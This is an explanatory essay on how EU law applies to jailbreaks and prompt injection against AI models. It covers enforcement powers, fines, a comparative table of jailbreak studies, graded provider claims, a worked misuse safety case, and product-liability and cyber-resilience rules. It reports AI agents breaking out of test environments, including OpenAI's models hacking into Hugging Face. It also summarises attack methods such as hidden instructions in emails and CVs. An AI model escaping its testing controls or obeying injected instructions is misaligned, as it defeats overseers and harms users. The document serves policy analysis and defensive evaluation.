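Article 93 allows the Commission to request mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and read literally, the article does not require an evaluation before such a request. Both kinds of request must still be "necessary and appropriate", so a recall over a weakness that a filter could repair would be difficult to justify.

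In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model before finishing its investigation if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. This power is the nearest European equivalent to the US suspension of Fable 5, but it is based on a safety law instead of export controls. The rules on these procedures took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

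Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a provider that tested carefully and was surprised by a completely new kind of jailbreak would have a good defence. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine is imposed, and can ask the Court of Justice to review the decision afterwards.

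### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, says providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

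Huxiu links the requests to a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. In the most serious incident, OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. These were failures to control models during testing and did not involve jailbreaking a finished product.

Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public fine, recall or formal decision over a jailbreak. However, the information requests are confidential, so the AI Office may have asked about particular jailbreaks without outsiders knowing.

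The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the Act. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. Huxiu argues that this makes it unclear whether Article 55 covers a model that its developer is still testing and may never release. The Code also covers risk management during development, but signatories follow it voluntarily if the Act does not apply. The gap matters less for jailbreaks because the public cannot jailbreak a model that only the company's staff can use.

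### Companies that set their own thresholds

The main criticism of the Code is that it lets a company choose the standard it judges itself by. Suppose a second company sells a similar model and accepts the biological risk if an expert would need at least five hours to find a universal jailbreak. Testers break both models in seven hours. The first company, which set its limit at 20 hours, has to reassess its model and perhaps withdraw it. The second can point to its framework and leave its model on sale. A company could therefore be worse off for setting a demanding standard, which could discourage its competitors from setting one.

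Huxiu argues more broadly that companies' reviews of their own safety cannot replace legal accountability. It cites reports that OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communications by the company's models in May but let the training continue. Regulators also have trouble getting information. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

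Defenders of the Code can reply that a company may write its own criteria, but that does not make them sufficient. The company has to justify them, include a safety margin and keep its framework in line with the state of the art. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes safety margins and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour in its outline of such a framework. The AI Office sees the signatories' unredacted frameworks, so it can compare them and ask the second company why it considers five hours enough when a competitor requires 20. If the answer is poor, the Commission can find that the company has breached Article 55 even though it followed its own framework exactly.

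There is also a practical case for flexibility, because nobody has shown how many hours a biological safeguard must resist jailbreaking to be acceptable. If the Code had set a five-hour minimum in July 2025, it might have been too demanding for most companies at the time and too easy for the best ones a year later. A minimum would also have given companies a reason to choose testers who worked slowly.

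The reply explains the law convincingly, but it depends on a regulator that can challenge some of the world's richest technology companies on technical questions. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Until the AI Office rejects a company's criteria or publicly accepts them, other providers will have little guidance on how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough.

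## What a provider can truthfully claim

The AI Office has not publicly accepted or rejected any company's safeguards, so each provider has to decide for itself what it can honestly say about them. The main tests it could cite differ in almost every respect:

| Case and date | Attacker | Access | What counted as success | Cost or effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | A search program | Weights of open models, ordinary access to closed ones | A reply without a refusal phrase | 256,000 tests per suffix | At least one of four suffixes worked on 46.9% of requests to GPT-4 |
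| Anil and colleagues, 2024 | Researchers with a very long prompt | Ordinary | A harmful answer | 256 invented examples | Worked consistently on Claude 2.0 |
| Hughes and colleagues, 2024 | A program making random changes | Ordinary | Harmful information in at least one answer | $9, at 100 attempts per request | About half of the requests to GPT-4o |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 members of the public | Instant grading, and classifiers that stayed the same all week | One technique for eight questions on chemical weapons | About 3,700 hours in total | One universal jailbreak |
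| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | Programs and over 500 people | Knowledge of the defence, sometimes its scores | Each defence's own test | Not measured | Over 90% against most of 12 defences |
| UK AISI's comparison, December 2025 | An expert | Often more than the public has | A universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes for one system, over seven hours for the other | Found in both |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Experts | Privileged | A universal jailbreak for hacking | Six hours | Found |
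| Bounty for Claude Fable 5, by June 2026 | Outside participants | Bounty programme | A universal jailbreak | Over 1,000 hours | None found |
| Franco, 2026 | A language model that rewrites its prompts | The model without a finished product's filters | A harmful answer to one request | Usually no more than two rewrites | 5.0% of requests to Fable 5 |
| Timm and colleagues, July 2026 | A program and one expert, using fixed attacks | Ordinary | One technique that works on 75% of a domain's requests | $58 on average for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro | None found for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol |

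These results do not fit on one scale, because nobody can convert an expert's hours into dollars or automated tests. Even one organisation's prices can vary with its method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* prices a universal cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $24, but FAR.AI's estimate is $206 when it discounts similar jailbreaks. According to Timm and colleagues, the choice of method changes the prices but not the order of the models.

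A provider can run the same cheap automated test on each model and subject to learn where its safeguards are weakest, but it can't use the test to predict how successful an expert would be. FAR.AI's expert found far more universal jailbreaks than its program did with the same toolkit, but both tended to do best on the same combinations of model and subject. Across ten such combinations, the rank correlation between their success rates was 0.93.

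### Testing the three premises

The argument that no provider can comply with EU law has three premises: attackers can jailbreak every frontier model, EU law requires resilience to manipulation, and a model that attackers can jailbreak is not resilient.

Attackers can almost certainly jailbreak every frontier model if one harmful answer on any subject counts as a jailbreak. The evidence is strong but incomplete for universal jailbreaks that give real help with weapons or hacking, because the tests of Fable 5 in the table did not produce one.

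EU law requires resilience only of high-risk systems. A frontier model's provider can meet its duties under Article 55 of the AI Act even if someone later jailbreaks the model.

The claim that a model is not resilient if attackers can jailbreak it also depends on what "jailbreak" means. The claim is plausible if an easy, public technique gives strangers reliable help with a biological weapon, but much less plausible if one persistent user got the model to produce a single piece of misinformation.

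The argument therefore switches between two meanings of "jailbreak". Attackers can jailbreak every model in the loose sense, but that does not make every model unfit for the market. A jailbreak in the strict sense would be a serious failure, but nobody has shown that every model is vulnerable to one.

A critic can make a better argument from what providers know than from the claim that every model can be jailbroken. The provider of a high-risk system must sign a declaration that it conforms to the AI Act. Article 15 requires such systems to be "resilient" against attackers, without qualifying the word, and Jugel's slides from the AI Office list a duty to "ensure resilience against adversarial attacks". Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the defences they attacked, and leading developers admit that they expect more jailbreaks. On this view, a provider that builds on a frontier model and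 signs the declaration is vouching for something it has good reason to doubt.

This argument still depends on reading "resilient" to mean that attacks fail. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for software and connected devices, is evidence against that reading. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system that meets those rules also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, provided that its declaration demonstrates the required "level of cybersecurity protection". The rules require "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a non-binding document written by Commission staff, adds that a product does not have to be free of all vulnerabilities. Legislators could hardly have let a product satisfy Article 15 in this way if Article 15 required every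 attack to fail.

A critic can rightly object that the proviso keeps the required level as a separate condition and does not define how high it is. But a level is a matter of degree, so the proviso is consistent with a standard that an imperfect system can meet.

The general conclusion therefore does not hold, but a narrower one is hard to dispute. Once Article 15 applies, a provider cannot truthfully declare that a high-risk system conforms if it knows that an easy, public attack reliably manipulates the system in a way that harms people, and has done nothing to address the attack.

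### Five claims, graded

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it | How long it stays true | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cannot be jailbroken" | A proof that covers the model and everything around it | One success | It may be false already | Never justified for a frontier chatbot |
| "Resilient to manipulation" | Adaptive tests of the whole system against a stated level | A cheap attack that works reliably | Until the system changes or attackers learn something new | Too vague alone |
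| "No universal jailbreak found in a stated number of hours by stated testers" | A complete record of the tests | A success missing from the record, or an inflated number of hours | Permanently, as a statement about the past | Sound |
| "Meets a published minimum standard" | Independent tests against a named version of the standard | A failure of a kind the standard covers | Until the model or the standard changes | Sound but modest |
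| "Residual risk is acceptable because of layered safeguards" | A reasoned threshold, and evidence that risk stays below it | A technique that passes every layer and gives serious help | Until the next reassessment, or until such a technique spreads | Defensible with a full safety case |

Testing cannot show that a frontier chatbot "cannot be jailbroken", because the next attack may differ from all the earlier ones. A provider could make a similar claim about a much simpler product. If ordinary software lets a model choose only among 50 replies that staff have written, no prompt can make the product give any other reply, though an attacker might still make it choose the wrong one.

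A provider that calls its system "resilient to manipulation" repeats the law's wording without saying how resilient the system is. A buyer may think this means that attacks fail, when the provider means only that it took appropriate measures. The provider of a recruitment tool could instead say that hidden instructions changed the ranking of applicants in 3 of 3,000 attempts by testers who knew the tool's defences. A buyer can compare that result with another tool's if the tests were similar.

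A statement about hours of testing stays true even if someone finds a jailbreak the next day, but it then becomes a poor guide to the product. It can also give too favourable an impression by omission, as the bounty result for Fable 5 would have if Anthropic had not disclosed UK AISI's early progress. A provider making this claim honestly also states the model version, what access the testers had, how it defines "universal" and the results of any tests that went worse.

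FAR.AI's Minimal Standard covers far more attacks than Timm and colleagues tried. A provider that did well in their tests can therefore say only that FAR.AI found no failure, which is slightly weaker than saying its model meets the standard. The provider should also give the standard's version number, because FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences improve.

The claim about residual risk combines facts with a judgement. One of those facts is whether the layers fail independently. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks together let through 0.1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same attacks.

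The provider also has to specify which risks its claim covers. Anthropic publishes a list of the cyber activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block, such as writing ransomware, and those they should allow, such as debugging. Anthropic does not try to stop people from extracting the model's system prompt, which it publishes anyway. Outsiders can use the list to distinguish a failure of the safeguards from something they were never meant to prevent.

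A company's own tolerance for risk is a weak basis for judging whether the remaining risk is low enough. In its July 2026 guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission rejects that basis for products the Act covers. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that manufacturers have to measure risk against a regulatory threshold, whatever their commercial strategy or costs. The guidance does not govern the AI Act, but a regulator could reasonably take the same approach there.

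### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. The paper describes one kind of safety case for models that cannot help with serious misuse, and another for models that could but have safeguards.

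Researchers from UK AISI, Redwood Research and other groups have published a detailed example of a case based on safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer who wants to show that an AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a set threshold. The developer has to support three claims:

- The assistant can raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one identified route to harm.
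- Testing and prompt repairs keep the risk from that route below the threshold.
- The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Specialists write requests that a novice might make, and a red team tries to get answers to them. For each tester, the developer plots the number of answers against the time spent getting past the safeguards. The system does not ban the testers, since that would interrupt their work. Another team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the testers' totals.

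The developer then estimates how much the lost time reduces the danger. Let *r* be the number of requests answered, *Q* the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the days spent evading safeguards to get those answers. If *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds after a given number of days, then

*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days)

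The safeguards make the novice take longer to achieve the same progress. To estimate the risk, the developer averages the chance of success across attackers willing to spend different amounts of time, then multiplies it by the number of attempts per year and the damage from each success. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant to get the risk that the assistant adds.

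Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year each spend 60 days on an attack. If they have to spend 40 of those days evading safeguards, they get only 20 days of useful help:

| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 0.10 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1.5% | 0.15 | 0.05 |

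If the threshold is 0.1 additional successes a year, the developer can release the assistant with its safeguards but not without them. If someone then publishes a universal jailbreak that takes minutes to use, the assistant becomes almost as dangerous as the unprotected version.

The developer therefore keeps testing after release. It pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice. It also commits to reducing the risk within a month of seeing it approach the threshold. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers needed time to carry out their plans. A month was therefore fast enough, but that result depends on the simulation's assumed numbers.

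The weakest step is inferring real-world harm from testers' hours. A developer can measure how long its red team needs, and somebody else can repeat the test. But hardly any data exist on how many people attempt such attacks, how long they persist or how much an extra week of work discourages them. The example relies on "expert assessment" for these figures and for the claim that the test requests are representative. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

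They argue that an uncertain risk model is usually better than none. This is reasonable, since a company that releases an AI model makes the same guesses anyway, and the calculation at least lets others criticize them. In the example above, the assistant would exceed the threshold if 25 people a year made an attempt instead of ten. A regulator could ask the provider how it knows the number is not 25.

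The claim about novices is also harder to support than it was in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, so its safeguards have to stop experts too. In a cyberattack, a few answers from the model can cause great harm, and the harm can follow quickly. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that either condition makes their kind of case difficult to make.

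### The cost of claiming too much

A provider that exaggerates to officials can be fined under the AI Act. *CHAPTER XII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act's penalty rules, lists a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to national authorities or assessment bodies. Providers of general-purpose models that mislead the Commission face a higher maximum, the same as for breaching Article 55, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

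These fines apply to answers to official requests, not to marketing slogans. But a company that advertises a model as impossible to jailbreak may later have to give the AI Office test records that list successful jailbreaks.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers advertising to consumers. It prohibits false claims that are likely to affect what people buy, and claims that are literally true but deceptive in their overall presentation. An advert that placed "1,000 hours of testing" beside the words "completely safe" could break the rule even if the number was right. Authorities can require a company to produce evidence for its factual claims. The directive allows obvious exaggeration, but "cannot be jailbroken" sounds like a statement of fact.

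A court would still have to decide whether the claim was likely to affect a purchase. Someone choosing a chatbot for homework may not care whether a stranger can use it to ask about explosives, but someone choosing an agent to manage their email has much more reason to care whether a hidden instruction can take it over. False claims about prompt injection are therefore probably riskier for a provider than false claims about jailbreaks. An employer that buys a recruitment tool is not a consumer, so it would have to rely on its contract or on separate rules about misleading advertising to businesses.

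The new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used online. According to the European Commission's FAQs, a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the product is presented, so a provider that promises complete security gives an injured person a better argument that the product is defective.

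Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) highlights a change that matters for jailbreaks. Manufacturers used to be responsible only for the product as it was when they put it on the market. If they can still update it, they are now also responsible for defects caused by an update or by their failure to supply a security update.

A hidden instruction in an email might make an agent delete a family's photographs. If the provider had known about the weakness for months and could have fixed it, the family would have a good argument that the agent was defective. The provider could not reduce its liability by pointing out that an outsider wrote the instruction.

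The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. An applicant who missed an interview because a rival had hidden text in a CV could not claim compensation under it. If someone used a jailbroken model to plan an attack, the victims would have to prove that the defect caused their injuries, which could be difficult if the same information was available elsewhere.

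### "Known exploitable vulnerabilities"

The Cyber Resilience Act has the strictest wording of any of these laws. It requires manufacturers to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. It is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions".

A jailbreak fits the ordinary meaning of these words. It uses a weakness in the model or its filters, and if it works on the finished product, an adversary can use it in practice. Recital 51 of the Act gives "adversarial attacks" as an example of a vulnerability specific to AI.

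However, the Act is mainly concerned with protecting a product and its users from attackers. It requires protection of data and commands against manipulation "not authorised by the user", but when a user jailbreaks a chatbot to ask about weapons, the user is doing the manipulating. Prompt injection fits the Act much better, since an outsider takes control of a product against its user's wishes. *AI in every product the 24 hour reporting duty included*, by the law firm CMS, treats injection through documents, emails or web pages as a vulnerability that usually arises from how a company builds a model into its product. Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have settled whether a user's own jailbreak counts under the Act.

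A manufacturer knows of a particular vulnerability if a tester has reported a working technique, but not if it only has a general expectation that jailbreaks exist. In its FAQs, the European Commission tells manufacturers to consider what access an attacker needs and whether other protections would stop the attack. A technique that worked only because the testers could see a classifier's scores might therefore not be exploitable in practice, but one that works on the first attempt from an ordinary account clearly is.

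A manufacturer can know about prompt injection and have no complete fix for it, which is rarely true of ordinary software flaws. Read literally, the Act might keep every agent that reads web pages off the market, but the requirement applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment", which leaves some room for judgement. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance is that manufacturers cannot eliminate all risk, but may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose if the available measures are not enough. For example, if a shopping agent still obeys one hidden instruction in 200, its maker could make it ask the user before every payment.

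Many AI products are outside the Act altogether, because it depends on how people use the software:

| Product | Probably covered? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that people use only through a browser | No |
| The same chatbot's phone app | Yes, along with the developer's own servers that the app needs |
| A toy or smart speaker with a built-in assistant | Yes |
| A desktop program that uses another company's model | Yes, and its maker has to check that the model does not compromise its security |
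| Free open-source software that nobody earns money from | No |

The Act could therefore cover a jailbreak typed into a phone app but not the same jailbreak typed into a website. *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, says that browser access alone does not bring software within the Act.

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 of the AI Act starts to apply to recruitment tools. A recruitment tool that runs only in a browser will normally have to comply with Article 15 alone. If employers install it on their computers, it must comply with both laws. The provider can then use its compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but must still show separately that the tool is accurate and robust. By default, the provider follows the AI Act's assessment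 procedure for both laws.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report vulnerabilities that malicious actors are exploiting, even in products already on the market. They must send a warning within 24 hours of finding out, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Recital 68 exempts weaknesses found through good-faith testing. A manufacturer therefore doesn't have to report a bounty hunter's jailbreak of its phone app, but it probably does have to report a criminal's use of a prompt injection to steal a customer's emails through that app. CMS puts the maximum fine for breaking the Act at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.
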